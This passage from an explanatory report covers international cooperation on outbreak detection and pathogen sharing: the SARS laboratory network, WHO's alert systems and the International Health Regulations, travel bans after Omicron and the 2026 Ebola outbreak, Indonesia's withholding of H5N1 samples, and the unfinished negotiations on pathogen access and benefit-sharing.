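The network may have succeeded because competitors would share through WHO when they would not share directly with one another. WHO had no laboratory trying to identify the virus, and it ran the website and the daily calls, so no member had to entrust its data to a rival. Ten years later, *Progress in Global Surveillance and Response Capacity* credited WHO's leadership with making timely exchange possible. The Frankfurt laboratory, one of the German members, also described the effort as led by WHO, though Berger (2004) attributes the quick breakthrough more specifically to the exchange of patient samples and reagents.

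Secrecy may have slowed the search for HIV without being the main reason it took longer to identify than the SARS virus. MIT Technology Review reports that identifying the SARS virus took less than two weeks, while identifying HIV took most of three years, with laboratories working in secret. It calls global collaboration the decisive factor, but also notes that technology had improved by the time of SARS and that HIV was much harder to find, partly because years can pass between infection and illness.

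The members' earlier work together explains their cooperation at least as well as WHO's neutrality does. WHO chose laboratories that had already taken part in its investigations, and it modelled the network partly on its influenza network, which had been preparing for a pandemic for years. The Rotterdam and Paris laboratories were national influenza centres. The network therefore barely tested whether WHO's neutrality could get laboratories with no shared history to cooperate. That neutrality also did not give the network early access to what the military researchers in Beijing knew. They faced pressure from their own government's official position, which a neutral website in Geneva could not remove.

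The network's small size probably helped too, because thirteen laboratories can join one telephone call and each can notice if another takes results without giving any. In a larger exercise in 2004, Drosten, Doerr and colleagues sent samples of inactivated virus to 58 participants from the network's successor and other reference institutions (*SARS Molecular Detection External Quality Assurance*, 2004). Fifty-one detected the virus in every sample above a set concentration and reported none in the negative samples. The exercise shows that WHO could organise a larger group to check its tests, but it gives little evidence about whether 58 laboratories would have shown one another unpublished discoveries, which was harder to ask of them.

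The most intense period lasted only a month, which also mattered. A laboratory can delay a paper for a few weeks without losing much, especially if it knows it will be allowed to publish its own part soon. By late 2003, with the outbreak over, the search for the virus's origin had stalled. Reporters blamed difficulties in international collaboration, complex Chinese research policy and a shortage of staff at WHO, so having WHO as convener was evidently not enough. But tracing a virus's origin is a harder scientific problem than identifying the virus, and the search might have stalled anyway.

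Cooperation continued after the emergency. *Laboratory Diagnosis of Four Recent Sporadic Cases of Community-acquired SARS* reports that four laboratories worked together to identify four infections after new SARS cases appeared in Guangdong from December 2003. The group was small and its task narrow, which fits the view that size and existing ties mattered at least as much as WHO's neutrality. However, a single successful network that had all these conditions is not enough to determine which were necessary.

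## WHO's alert networks and the legal duty to report outbreaks

When SARS appeared in Guangdong in late 2002, China had no treaty duty to tell other countries about it. The International Health Regulations (IHR) then covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever. In 2005 WHO's member states adopted a new version that applies to any serious health event, whatever its cause. It took effect in 2007 and eventually bound 196 states. WHO also searches for outbreaks itself, which matters most when a government is slow to report.

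### From a news story to a field team

Canada's health department developed the Global Public Health Intelligence Network (GPHIN) with WHO in the late 1990s. Its software searches news services around the clock in several languages and scores each story for relevance. It passes on the highest-scoring stories automatically and discards the lowest, and analysts read those in between. In November 2002, GPHIN picked up a Chinese report of respiratory illness in Guangdong, more than two months before Stephen Cunnion wrote to ProMED. The report did not lead to an international alert.

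From May 2019, GPHIN sent no alerts abroad for over a year because managers at Canada's public health agency had begun to require senior approval for them. Its analysts still read the news but could no longer issue alerts on their own authority. Canada's auditor general found in 2021 that GPHIN had issued no alert about the new coronavirus, although a daily bulletin for Canadian officials had linked to a news story on Wuhan on 31 December 2019.

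WHO's analysts now rely mainly on Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS), a platform WHO launched in 2017 and developed with the European Commission's research centre. It gathers news stories, government notices, social media posts and the output of services such as ProMED and HealthMap, and sorts them by disease and place. National health agencies can use it too, so their analysts may see the same items as WHO's.

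Most of this work is discarding information. In 2025 a WHO team screened 224,000 items from official sources and the media and identified 116 major events, according to WHO's *How a little-known virus on a cruise ship* (2026). That is about one event for every 1,900 items. Seventy needed an immediate response from WHO. The count excludes any outbreaks the team missed.

If a story looks serious, WHO asks the government concerned whether it is true. WHO normally sends the question to the country's National IHR Focal Point, an office that every state must have and that WHO can reach at any hour. The focal point may reply that the story is false, that the outbreak is real but under control, or that the country wants help.

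WHO can ask for help from the Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network (GOARN), which it set up in 2000. Its members are several hundred public health institutes, laboratories, universities and aid organisations. WHO circulates a request, members offer epidemiologists, laboratory staff or logistics specialists, and WHO assembles a team and sends it. The team still needs the host government's consent. In late March 2003, WHO experts in Beijing waited more than a week for permission to travel to Guangdong, while SARS was spreading in hospitals in Hong Kong and Toronto.

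### What a state must report

Under the IHR, a government should be able to assess an urgent event within 48 hours of hearing about it at national level. It uses a test in Annex 2 of the treaty. Smallpox, polio from wild virus, a new subtype of human influenza and SARS are always notifiable. For any other event, officials answer four questions:

1. Is the public health impact serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
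3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

Two yes answers make the event notifiable, even if nobody knows the cause. Article 6 then gives the state 24 hours from its assessment to notify WHO, so a ministry can comply fully and still report weeks after the first patient fell ill. The fourth question is awkward for governments because a state is more likely to have to report an event when the report is likely to bring travel bans.

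After notifying, the state must keep sending WHO details such as case numbers, laboratory results and the control measures it has taken. The 2005 text does not mention genetic sequences, so it is arguable whether "laboratory results" includes them. Article 11 limits how widely WHO may share what a state has told it until certain conditions are met, such as WHO confirming international spread.

Article 12 lets WHO's director-general declare a public health emergency of international concern. The event must be extraordinary, endanger other states through the spread of disease, and potentially require a coordinated international response. A committee of outside experts advises on the decision and on temporary recommendations, such as screening travellers. The recommendations lapse after three months unless the director-general renews them, and states have no legal duty to follow them.

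Article 43 limits how other countries may respond to one that reports an outbreak. They may take stricter measures than WHO recommends, but these must have a scientific basis and must not restrict travel or trade more than reasonably available alternatives that would protect people equally well. A state that turns away travellers or goods, or delays them for more than 24 hours, must explain its health reasons to WHO within 48 hours of doing so. WHO can ask the state to reconsider but cannot order it to lift a ban. The affected country can ask for talks, but can go to arbitration only if both governments have accepted it.

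### When a government refuses

Article 9 allows WHO to use reports from sources other than the state concerned, including the media, though it must try to verify them with that state before acting. Article 10 obliges the state to give at least a first reply within 24 hours. In the invented example of ten trading countries, these rules would increase *p*, the chance that a hidden outbreak comes to light anyway. The rules protect informants less well than ProMED does, because WHO may keep a source confidential only where it can justify doing so.

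If the government turns down an offer of help, WHO may share what it knows with other states when the danger is great enough. The director-general can also declare an emergency over the government's objection. If the two sides don't agree within 48 hours, the director-general consults the committee and decides.

WHO used publicity against Tanzania in September 2019. It had heard unofficially of a death from suspected Ebola in Dar es Salaam and of other possible cases, and had repeatedly asked for details. Tanzania said it had no Ebola but did not send the clinical data and test results WHO needed to check this. WHO then published a statement describing the missing information. Other governments could warn their travellers, but WHO had no right to enter a hospital or take a sample, and the IHR provide no fine for governments that fail to respond. Governments can also answer late, as China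 did in January 2020 when it took two days to reply to WHO's first request about Wuhan.

### Omicron, November 2021

Scientists in Botswana and South Africa detected the Omicron variant of the coronavirus within days of one another. In Botswana, a laboratory that routinely sequenced samples noticed an unfamiliar set of mutations in samples from 11 November. In South Africa, a private laboratory noticed that a common PCR test, which looks for three stretches of the virus's genome, kept failing to detect one of them in patients who were otherwise clearly positive. Sequencing showed that mutations had altered that stretch.

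Botswana and South Africa uploaded Omicron sequences to GISAID in the week of 22 November. South Africa reported the variant to WHO on 24 November and told the public the next day. WHO declared it a variant of concern within three days of the first upload, according to Viana, Moyo and colleagues, who took part in the discovery (*Rapid epidemic expansion of the SARS-CoV-2 Omicron variant in southern Africa*, 2022).

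Travel bans followed just as fast. On the evening of 25 November, Britain announced that it would stop flights from six southern African countries from noon the next day. The United States barred most foreigners who had recently been in any of eight countries, starting on 29 November. WHO had advised against such bans. Dutch health officials then found Omicron in a sample taken on 19 November, before South Africa announced the variant, but the American ban did not cover the Netherlands. South Africa's foreign ministry likened the bans to punishing the country for being good at sequencing.

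South African tourism associations estimated that their members lost about 1 billion rand in cancelled bookings within days, at the start of the summer season. That figure probably overstates what the travel bans alone cost, since the associations wanted the bans lifted and some tourists would have cancelled because of the variant itself. Tulio de Oliveira, who led South Africa's sequencing network, also warned that the loss of flights could cause his laboratories to run out of imported chemicals they needed to study Omicron.

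Officials in Washington and London defended the bans as a way to gain time for booster vaccinations and for research on how dangerous the variant was. This was a reasonable aim on 25 November, when nobody knew how severe Omicron would be. Early restrictions can reduce the number of infected arrivals. Chinazzi, Davis and colleagues (2020) estimated in *Science* that the closure of Wuhan in January 2020 cut the number of cases carried to other countries by nearly 80% until mid-February. They also found that even a 90% cut in travel to and from mainland China would have little effect on an epidemic unless people also reduced local transmission.

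For Omicron, the bans came too late to do much. In *Genomic assessment of invasion dynamics of SARS-CoV-2 Omicron BA.1*, Tsui, McCrone and colleagues (2023) compared more than 115,000 genomes and identified over 6,000 separate introductions into England. Six of the eight largest English chains of infection had already begun by 22 November, when southern Africa first reported the variant. Infected travellers kept arriving after the bans because Omicron had already spread to other well-connected countries. The study cannot show how many introductions the bans prevented, so they may still have gained England a little time. Britain dropped the restrictions in mid-December and the United States at the end of the month.

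South African scientists kept reporting variants after the travel bans of November 2021, announcing two more Omicron lineages, BA.4 and BA.5, the following spring. But they were committed to open data, and laboratories elsewhere would soon have found the variants anyway. A health ministry might decide not to report an outbreak that was harder for others to detect, especially if its country had a larger tourist trade to lose.

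### New rules, and a large member leaves

WHO's member states amended the IHR in June 2024, adding a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", for events that are spreading widely and threaten to overwhelm health systems. They also agreed to create a financing mechanism for poorer countries and a committee to help states carry out the rules. The committee cannot punish anyone, and the amendments introduced no penalty for hiding an outbreak or for banning travel from a country that reports one. A separate treaty, the Pandemic Agreement, covers access to pathogens and the products made from them.

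The amendments took effect in September 2025 for states that had not rejected them. The United States had rejected them in July. Health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and secretary of state Marco Rubio argued that the terms were vague and threatened American sovereignty. The sovereignty objection is hard to reconcile with the text, since WHO's emergency recommendations are still advice that governments can ignore, as many did over Omicron. A government might still dislike the political pressure such advice creates.

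The United States, which had been WHO's largest funder, left the organization in January 2026, a year after giving notice. According to a *JAMA* headline cited by the Medical University of Innsbruck (2026), the hantavirus outbreak that May was the first test of the American public health response since the withdrawal.

### How fast news travelled in 2026

WHO learned of two outbreaks within four days in May 2026. One was a small hantavirus cluster on a cruise ship, and the other became a very large Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC).

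| Event in 2026 | Cruise ship | Ebola in the DRC |
|---|---|---|
| First known patient falls ill | 6 April | 24 April |
| WHO hears of the outbreak | 2 May | 5 May |
| Laboratory identifies the virus | 2 May | 15 May |
| First complete genome is public | 8 May | 18 May |

The ship, the *Hondius*, left Argentina on 1 April to cross the South Atlantic. The first patient died on board on 11 April, and nobody tested him for infection, according to WHO's *Hantavirus cluster linked to cruise ship travel, Multi-country* (2026). An announcement of the death alarmed the passengers, and some left the ship at Saint Helena. Homeland Security News Wire's *Hantavirus at Sea* (2026) reports that they travelled on to twelve countries before anyone notified WHO.

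Once officials suspected an outbreak, they shared the news quickly. The authorities on Saint Helena told the British focal point about two unexplained deaths and further cases, and the British told the Dutch, whose flag the ship flew. On 2 May the Netherlands posted a warning on the European Union's alert system, according to the EU's disease control agency (ECDC, 2026). Britain notified WHO that day, and a South African laboratory identified hantavirus in a passenger in intensive care. WHO informed focal points worldwide on 3 May.

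WHO also alerted twelve countries whose nationals had got off at Saint Helena, and it says this warning led to the discovery of a patient in Zurich. Homeland Security News Wire lists the United States among twelve destinations. If these were the same twelve countries, WHO was still warning the United States after it withdrew from the organization.

The Swiss reference laboratory confirmed on 5 May that its patient had Andes virus, the one hantavirus known to pass between people. Three days later, Laubscher (2026) posted the full genome in *Complete sequence of Orthohantavirus andesense virus* on Virological, an open site where virologists discuss early results. Meanwhile, laboratories in Switzerland, South Africa, Senegal and the Netherlands were comparing data to check whether small differences between their sequences were real mutations or came from their different machines and software.

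On 10 May the virologist Gustavo Palacios posted the joint analysis. The sequences were almost identical, which suggested that the virus had passed from animals to people once, or at most a few times, and then spread from person to person. At a webinar ten days later, speakers from the laboratories agreed that contact with one another and WHO's coordination had helped, according to PHA4GE's *International collaboration aids unpacking of hantavirus genomics* (2026). These laboratories probably had less reason to compete than the SARS laboratories did, because Andes virus was already known and causes only about a hundred recorded cases a year.

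Diagnosis was much slower, coming about a month after the first illness, according to Koopmans, Brechot and colleagues (2026) in *Andes Virus on a Cruise Ship*. Few doctors outside South America know the disease, and most hospitals do not look for rare viruses without a reason. The disease's long incubation period also hid the connection between patients, since a fever that starts two or three weeks after another patient's may not look related.

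WHO presented the response as evidence that the system works when countries notify quickly and share data openly. The final count was 13 cases and three deaths, and by early July every known contact had completed 42 days of monitoring, according to WHO's *Hantavirus outbreak linked to cruise ship travel, Multi-locations* (2026). But Andes virus spreads poorly between people, and the same month-long delay with a more contagious virus could have started outbreaks in all twelve countries.

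Ebola spread more easily, in a place where it was harder to control. On 30 April, local staff reported a possible outbreak in Ituri, a north-eastern province of the DRC. A laboratory in the city of Bunia tested for Zaire virus, the most common cause of Ebola, and found none, so it sent samples to the national laboratory in Kinshasa, according to *2026 Ebola epidemic*. On 5 May, WHO's country office noticed social media reports of deaths in Mongbwalu, a gold-mining area. Four health workers there had died within four days, according to WHO's *EBOLA BUNDIBUGYO VIRUS DISEASE OUTBREAK* (2026).

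Those deaths were serious and unusual, which is enough for notification under Annex 2 without a diagnosis. The dates alone do not show whether the government was late, since the 24-hour limit starts only once national officials have assessed the event. A response team investigated on 13 May. Two days later the Kinshasa laboratory confirmed Bundibugyo virus, a rarer cause of Ebola with no approved vaccine or treatment, and the government declared an outbreak. By 16 May Ituri had 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths. The head of the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention said in Premium Times' *WHO declares Ebola outbreak in DRC, Uganda global health emergency* (2026) that late detection had let the virus spread unnoticed for weeks. WHO declared an international emergency on 17 May.

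There may have been earlier hints, but they were ambiguous. *Regional signals preceding the 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak* describes four clusters of illness resembling haemorrhagic fever that BEACON, the Boston University alert service, detected in the region in March and April. Initial tests were negative for three of the clusters and unresolved for the fourth. One cluster was in Kasaï, far from Ituri, and another, in Burundi, had tested negative for the major viruses of the Ebola family and more than 200 other microbes. An analyst who treated every such cluster as a new Ebola outbreak would have raised many false alarms.

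Sequencing again took only days. *Initial genomes from May 2026 Bundibugyo Virus Disease Outbreak*, posted on 18 May by the Virological user arambaut (2026), reported three new genomes from laboratories in the DRC and Uganda. They clustered together and differed from those of earlier outbreaks, which pointed to one recent jump from an animal, followed by spread between people in both countries. The results also mattered for vaccines, because the licensed Ebola vaccine targets Zaire virus, as David Matthews of the University of Bristol noted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to initial genomes of the Bundibugyo virus*. The Kinshasa laboratory has since maintained an open family tree of the virus with Nextstrain, in *BDBV outbreak resources* (2026).

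This openness could not make up for the late start or for the conflict in eastern Congo. By 17 November the DRC had 11,613 confirmed cases, including 5,678 deaths, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). Of the 720 deaths in the previous three weeks, 452 occurred outside treatment centres. WHO called insecurity the greatest obstacle to expanding the response.

### Uganda reports and pays for it

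Uganda confirmed its first case on 15 May and announced it the same day. The patient was a man who had crossed from the DRC for treatment. Jordan and Bahrain suspended entry for travellers from Uganda on 19 May. Canada and the Bahamas followed, according to MyJoyOnline's *Countries tighten travel rules as Ebola risk rises*. The United States barred non-citizens who had recently been in the DRC, Uganda or South Sudan, and soon extended the ban to permanent residents. The Straits Times' *US urges Ebola travel bans amid World Cup* (2026) reports that the US government urged European governments in June to impose restrictions too.

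WHO had advised against all of this, arguing that closed borders push people towards informal crossings where nobody can screen them (Business Today, *Why WHO has declared the Ebola outbreak in DR Congo and Uganda*, 2026). On 8 June, WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said in Kampala that Uganda was reporting openly and that the restrictions hurt its economy while doing little against the disease (allAfrica, *Uganda*, 2026).

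The CDC defended the American ban much as officials had defended the Omicron bans. Its order, quoted in IBTimes UK's *Rare Ebola Strain Border Panic Triggers Swift US Travel Bans* (2026), cited the serious risk of bringing Ebola into the country and the time needed to assess that risk and prepare. The argument for gaining time was stronger than in 2021, because Ebola spreads through direct contact with bodily fluids and had not already reached dozens of countries. The argument weakened over the following months. Uganda's outbreak officially ended on 27 August, after 20 confirmed cases and two deaths, but on 11 October the United States extended its ban for another 30 days.

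The CDC acknowledged Uganda's success, but pointed out that people were still arriving overland from the DRC. It cited a traveller who went from the DRC to Uganda, flew from Kampala to Nairobi on 2 October and died there three days later. Mohamed Janabi, WHO's regional director for Africa, replied that travel restrictions had no scientific backing as a way to control outbreaks, according to *US Extends Ebola Travel Notice for DRC, Uganda and South Sudan* (2026). The Kenyan case supports the CDC's claim that Ebola could leave through Uganda while Uganda itself had no outbreak, but it does not by itself justify turning away people from Uganda who have not been near the DRC.

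Later in October, after another traveller had passed through Uganda and tested positive in Nigeria, Uganda barred people who had been to the DRC from transiting, according to Xinhua's *Uganda bars travelers with DRC travel history from transiting* (2026). It also required all travellers to complete forms so that health workers could trace them. Uganda was now restricting travel itself, though more narrowly than the United States. Under Article 43, a government should prefer the narrower measure if it gives the same protection, but WHO can only ask it to.

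## Indonesia's refusal to share flu viruses and the unfinished treaty on pathogen sharing

The IHR require governments to report outbreaks but do not clearly require them to share virus samples. Around the start of 2007 Indonesia, the country with the most human cases of H5N1 bird flu, stopped sending samples to WHO's laboratories because foreign companies could use them to make vaccines that Indonesia could not afford. WHO's member states settled the dispute in 2011 with an agreement that covers only pandemic influenza. They have since tried to write a similar agreement for other pathogens but had not agreed on a text as of November 2026.

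### Why Indonesia stopped sending samples

For about fifty years, countries had sent influenza viruses to WHO's network free of charge. Its main laboratories, in the United States, Britain, Japan and Australia, tracked how the viruses were changing and passed suitable ones to vaccine makers. The country that supplied a virus had no claim on any vaccine made from it.

Indonesia found its first human cases of H5N1 in July 2005 and sent samples to the CDC and the University of Hong Kong until the end of 2006. Its health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, and three colleagues later explained in a medical journal why it had stopped. According to CIDRAP's *Indonesia details reasons for withholding H5N1 viruses* (2008), a summary from an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, the dispute began over scientific credit. From April 2006, foreign scientists presented analyses of Indonesian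 viruses at international meetings without asking or even telling Indonesia. Others offered Indonesian experts co-authorship only when a paper was nearly finished. In guidance from March 2005, the WHO had promised that its laboratories would seek permission before publishing such results or passing samples outside the network.

In May 2006 a cluster of eight confirmed or probable cases appeared among blood relatives, and seven of them died. Critics abroad complained that only a small group of researchers linked to WHO and the CDC could see the genetic data. Indonesia thought the criticism was unfair, but it decided to have its sequences placed in GenBank. It began confirming cases in its own laboratories and kept sending physical samples to the CDC for risk assessment and vaccine development.

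Late that year, a journalist confirmed to officials in Jakarta that an Australian company intended to make a vaccine from a virus Indonesia had given to WHO's network. Our World Is Not For Sale, a campaign network, names the company as CSL and cites a *Jakarta Post* interview with an Indonesian official. Indonesia had not given permission and had no assured access to the vaccine. Its officials say they decided to stop sending samples in January 2007, while WHO dates the decision to December 2006. "Poorer countries shouldn't become a commercial target," Supari said, as quoted in CIDRAP's *Indonesia wants legal pact on sharing H5N1 samples*.

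The officials also argued that the IHR required countries to share information about an outbreak, not biological material, and that the Convention on Biological Diversity, a treaty adopted in 1992, gives states control over their own biological resources. Their reading of the IHR was reasonable, and the IHR's new version did not take effect until June 2007, after the refusal had begun.

Indonesia had also been talking to the American vaccine maker Baxter for several months about using its samples for a domestic vaccine, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *Indonesian avian flu stance reveals potential weakness in global system* (2007). The two signed a memorandum in February 2007. Baxter said it would not stop Indonesia from sharing samples with others, according to CIDRAP's *System for global pandemic vaccine development challenged*. A deal with a manufacturer was one of the few ways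 to get the assured supply that WHO's network did not offer, though the talks might also suggest that Indonesia was holding out for a better price.

### "The whole world at risk"

WHO's bluntest response came in August 2007, when David Heymann, its assistant director-general for communicable diseases, said that Indonesia was "putting the public health security of the whole world at risk", according to CIDRAP's *WHO: Indonesia's withholding of viruses endangers world* (2007). Scientists needed recent samples to see whether H5N1 was changing or becoming resistant to drugs, and manufacturers needed them to make a matching vaccine. Indonesia had said in May that it was sending three samples, but they contained no live virus. Heymann added that Indonesians would suffer too, because vaccines would not protect against the strains in their country.

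The danger to other countries is hard to dismiss. A strain that spread easily between people could have emerged unnoticed, and it would have reached other poor countries that had no part in the dispute. The warning about Indonesians is weaker because it assumed they would get a well-matched vaccine, and their government doubted that Indonesia could buy one.

Indonesia's refusal got other governments to negotiate. In May 2007, 17 developing countries proposed a resolution at the World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of WHO's members. According to CIDRAP, it called for affordable access to products made from their viruses and for researchers to get consent before using the viruses. The Assembly asked WHO to design a new sharing mechanism and a vaccine stockpile.

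Delegates at a meeting that November failed to agree on the mechanism. According to Clinica's *Indonesia shares flu virus samples as crisis persists*, Indonesia sent samples again on 22 February 2008, after its president reacted to Supari's accusation that the United States was misusing them. In July, CIDRAP still described the dispute as unresolved.

### The settlement of 2011

The World Health Assembly adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, or PIP Framework, in May 2011. It covers H5N1 and other influenza viruses that could cause a human pandemic, but not seasonal flu. It binds laboratories and companies through standard contracts and is not a treaty.

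One contract governs sample transfers between laboratories in WHO's network. Under it, the laboratories should not seek patents on the samples, and they must try to involve scientists from the supplying country in research and papers, which addresses Indonesia's complaint about credit. WHO also keeps an online record of where samples go.

Companies outside the network sign a different contract with WHO before they receive a virus. A maker of vaccines or antiviral drugs must choose at least two commitments from a list of six. For example, it can donate at least 10% of its pandemic vaccine to WHO as it comes off the production line, reserve at least 10% for WHO at an affordable price, or license its technology to manufacturers in developing countries. Manufacturers that use the network also make annual payments, which were set at a total of about $28 million, half the network's running costs.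 WHO spends most of the money on surveillance and preparedness, mainly in developing countries, and keeps the rest for responding to a pandemic.

WHO has collected these payments since 2012 and has signed contracts with large influenza vaccine makers. None of the reserved vaccine has been delivered, because no influenza pandemic has occurred since 2011. The AIDS Healthcare Foundation promoted an article, *Open access or open extraction?*, in which Tulio de Lima Campos, a bioinformatician in Brazil, and Taime Sylvester, a lecturer in Namibia, write that the framework secured virus samples but failed to deliver benefits reliably to the countries that supplied them. They attribute this conclusion to independent analysis but don't name any. The conclusion seems premature for the vaccine reserve, which has not yet been needed.

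They make a stronger case when they criticise the weak link between using a virus and owing something in return. The contracts apply to physical material. A company that designs an mRNA vaccine from a published sequence may never need a sample, so it may never have to sign a contract. COVID-19 exposed a larger gap, since the framework does not cover coronaviruses.

### What Article 12 promises

For most other pathogens, the main international rule on sharing benefits is the Nagoya Protocol, an addition to the Convention on Biological Diversity that took effect in 2014. Obtaining a physical sample may require the supplying country's permission and an agreement on sharing any resulting benefits. A laboratory following an epidemic through twenty countries could therefore need twenty agreements. The protocol also does not clearly cover genetic sequences posted online, as Asianet Newsable's *Global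 Biodiversity Fund Still Awaits Corporate Payments* (2026) explains.

The protocol allows a specialised international system to replace it for the material that system covers. WHO's member states decided to create one in the Pandemic Agreement, which they adopted in May 2025 after more than three years of negotiation. Eleven countries abstained, including Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Russia and Iran, according to Third World Network (2025), an advocacy group that follows the talks. Some had not finished their domestic procedures or wanted to see the missing annex first, and others disagreed with the content.

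Article 12 sets up the Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing (PABS) system. In the text WHO (2025) submitted to the Assembly, countries commit to quickly sharing samples and sequences of pathogens with pandemic potential and, "on an equal footing", to sharing the benefits fairly. All parts of the system must start at the same time, so access cannot begin while governments are still negotiating over vaccines.

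The most concrete promise applies in a pandemic emergency, the highest level of alarm under the amended IHR. Each participating manufacturer must sign a contract that gives WHO rapid access to a target of 20% of its vaccines, drugs and tests against the pathogen, as it produces them. The manufacturer must donate at least 10% of its production and reserve the rest of the target for WHO at affordable prices. A company making 50 million doses a month would aim to supply WHO with 10 million, at least 5 million of them free.

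That promise has gaps. The 20% is a target, with some flexibility for the part above the donation. Governments have not yet defined a "participating manufacturer", and a company that never signs owes nothing. The United States has left WHO, so American vaccine makers would have to sign without their government being part of the system. For an international emergency that does not qualify as a pandemic emergency, Article 12 requires only that the annex include "options" for access. This weaker clause could cover an epidemic like the one caused by Bundibugyo virus in the DRC, although the affected countries might need a vaccine just as badly.

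WHO would distribute the products according to risk and need, so a country would not earn extra doses by supplying the virus. This is fair to countries that have no outbreak to report. But in the invented example of ten trading countries, the others paid the reporting country directly, which gave it more reason to report. A common pool gives governments less reason to share, because a government can expect help from the pool whether or not it supplied anything.

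### Registered or anonymous users

Governments left the operating rules of PABS to an annex, which they had planned to finish by May 2026. Article 12 requires the system to address both traceability and open access to data, but it has no rule for when the two conflict. When users are anonymous, as in GenBank, nobody can check afterwards whether a company used a particular country's sequence.

De Lima Campos and Sylvester want every user to register with a verified institution and accept a standard data access agreement. They describe Brazilian laboratories that uploaded coronavirus sequences within hours and then could not find out who had downloaded them or for which products. Developed countries have objected that registration could slow research, undermine open access and make it harder for computers to exchange data automatically. De Lima Campos and Sylvester reply that many databases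 already require users to log in and still serve tens of thousands of researchers, and that automated systems can log in too, as they do in banking.

Their reply is persuasive about the login itself but less so about onward sharing, because the system would also need rules for users who want to redistribute the data or combine it with other data. Registration also cannot show how much a sequence contributed to a product. A company may examine thousands of sequences and build its vaccine on one that several countries could have supplied. The 20% clause avoids this problem, since a manufacturer that has signed owes the same share whichever sequence it used. Registration would then be useful mainly to make a company sign before it gets the data.

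Even before anyone downloads the data, only 16% of the sequences in GenBank and its European and Japanese partners include the country of origin, according to a 2024 study that Asianet Newsable cites. In the treaty negotiations, the leading proposals from Africa and Europe would both give each sample a permanent identifier that stays attached to any sequence made from it, but a sequence is only text, so a user can copy it without the identifier.

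### Binding contracts

In December 2025, more than 80 countries proposed draft standard contracts. They want these included in the annex so that companies know their obligations before they get access. Alternatively, the annex could set only minimum requirements and leave WHO to negotiate with each manufacturer later. Buder (2026), in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, an analysis for a German political foundation, reports that the European Union and other industrialised countries warned against obligations that apply in full from the earliest stages of research. Such obligations could slow development, burden small companies most, and lead companies and scientists to get their material outside the system.

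The last of these risks is the most serious. Most early research never leads to a product, so a duty at that stage would fall on many users with nothing to share. If the same sequence was available from an open database, companies could also avoid signing a strict contract, which would then produce neither data nor vaccines.

Developing countries reply that a promise to negotiate later is worth little, because by then the company will already have what it needs. South Centre's *Towards an Operative Pathogen ABS System* (2026), a paper from an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, argues that the annex cannot bind states to share while letting users choose whether to opt in. That seems a fair reading of "equal footing", though contracts could meet that standard without applying in full to every academic user.

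De Lima Campos and Sylvester's main evidence is COVID-19. They write that by late 2021 developed countries had given more than one dose per person, while developing countries had given fewer than four per hundred people. The second figure can describe only the poorest countries, since India had given more than a billion doses by then. Even so, the gap between the richest and poorest countries was very large, and scientists in several countries with little vaccine had shared their virus sequences.

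The record of voluntary payments also supports them. The Cali Fund, launched in 2025, asks companies that profit from genetic data on any living organism to contribute, and its founders expected about $1 billion a year. By 10 November 2026 it had received $10,588, from five small companies, according to Asianet Newsable. No major drug company had paid. The comparison with PABS is imperfect, because governments have not agreed on who should pay or how much, and companies want certificates showing that a payment covers their legal obligations. But the fund has raised only roughly a hundred-thousandth of the amount expected each year, which is evidence against relying on voluntary payments.

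Developing countries have made some progress. In May 2026 the Assembly extended the talks and expressly included developing "legally binding contracts" in the negotiators' task. Cullinan (2026) reports in *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* that nearly every regional bloc that spoke at the opening of the September round called for contracts. Governments still disagree about what the contracts should contain and when they should take effect.

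### How much control states should keep

The Africa Group, which represents African governments in the talks, proposes a "federated model" in which samples and raw data would stay with countries or regional institutions. According to *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026), a manufacturer would accept a data access agreement with the institution holding the material and sign a benefit-sharing contract with WHO. The European Union's "hybrid model" would instead connect existing laboratories and databases through common rules, with different kinds of access for different users. Buder notes that both models include a laboratory network coordinated by WHO, recognised databases and binding contracts.

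The African proposal would restore much of the bargaining power that supplying countries lose when a sequence appears online. But it could slow research, because a scientist comparing variants across a continent would depend on several institutions, any of which could delay access. The European proposal would disrupt current research less, but companies could avoid paying by using existing open routes. At the opening of the November session, Pakistan's delegate responded to the argument that manufacturers can find sequences elsewhere, saying that such availability "is not the same as timely, lawful, transparent, and traceable access". A careful company might prefer data with a clear legal status, though there is probably a limit to what it would pay.

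Governments also disagree about when a country must share. Many developed countries want every country to notify WHO within 24 hours of identifying a pathogen with pandemic potential, then supply samples and sequences on request. The European Union wants to prevent governments from staying silent about a discovery on the grounds that it poses no active risk, according to Ramakrishnan's *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Third World Network, 2026). Other countries reply that their scientists may find a new virus in remote wildlife that poses no immediate danger to people, and that they should assess the risk before notifying WHO. Both concerns are legitimate, but an assessment with no deadline would give a reluctant government an easy excuse for delay.

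Countries also disagree about which pathogens to cover, for a similar reason. Most developed countries want the definition to stay open, while many developing countries want firm limits so that they know what they must hand over. Some developed countries sought access to pathogens that might cause an international emergency but not a pandemic, without offering vaccines or drugs at that stage. One delegate from a developing country told Ramakrishnan that, as long as this continued, "we will not be able to take obligations to share". The delegate's position was close to Indonesia's in 2007, but was now a condition for accepting a duty to share.

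### After the November 2026 session

The ninth round of talks ran from 2 to 13 November 2026 and ended without an agreed text. At the opening, Indonesia said on behalf of the Group for Equity, a bloc of 33 mostly developing countries, that no country wanted its response to a pandemic to depend on charity. The Brazilian co-chair, Tovar da Silva Nunes, reported "significant progress" on access and benefits, according to Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026). Outsiders cannot easily judge that claim. Patnaik (2026) complained in *Sovereign Control Over Pathogen Information* that negotiators had kept journalists out of the entire September round.

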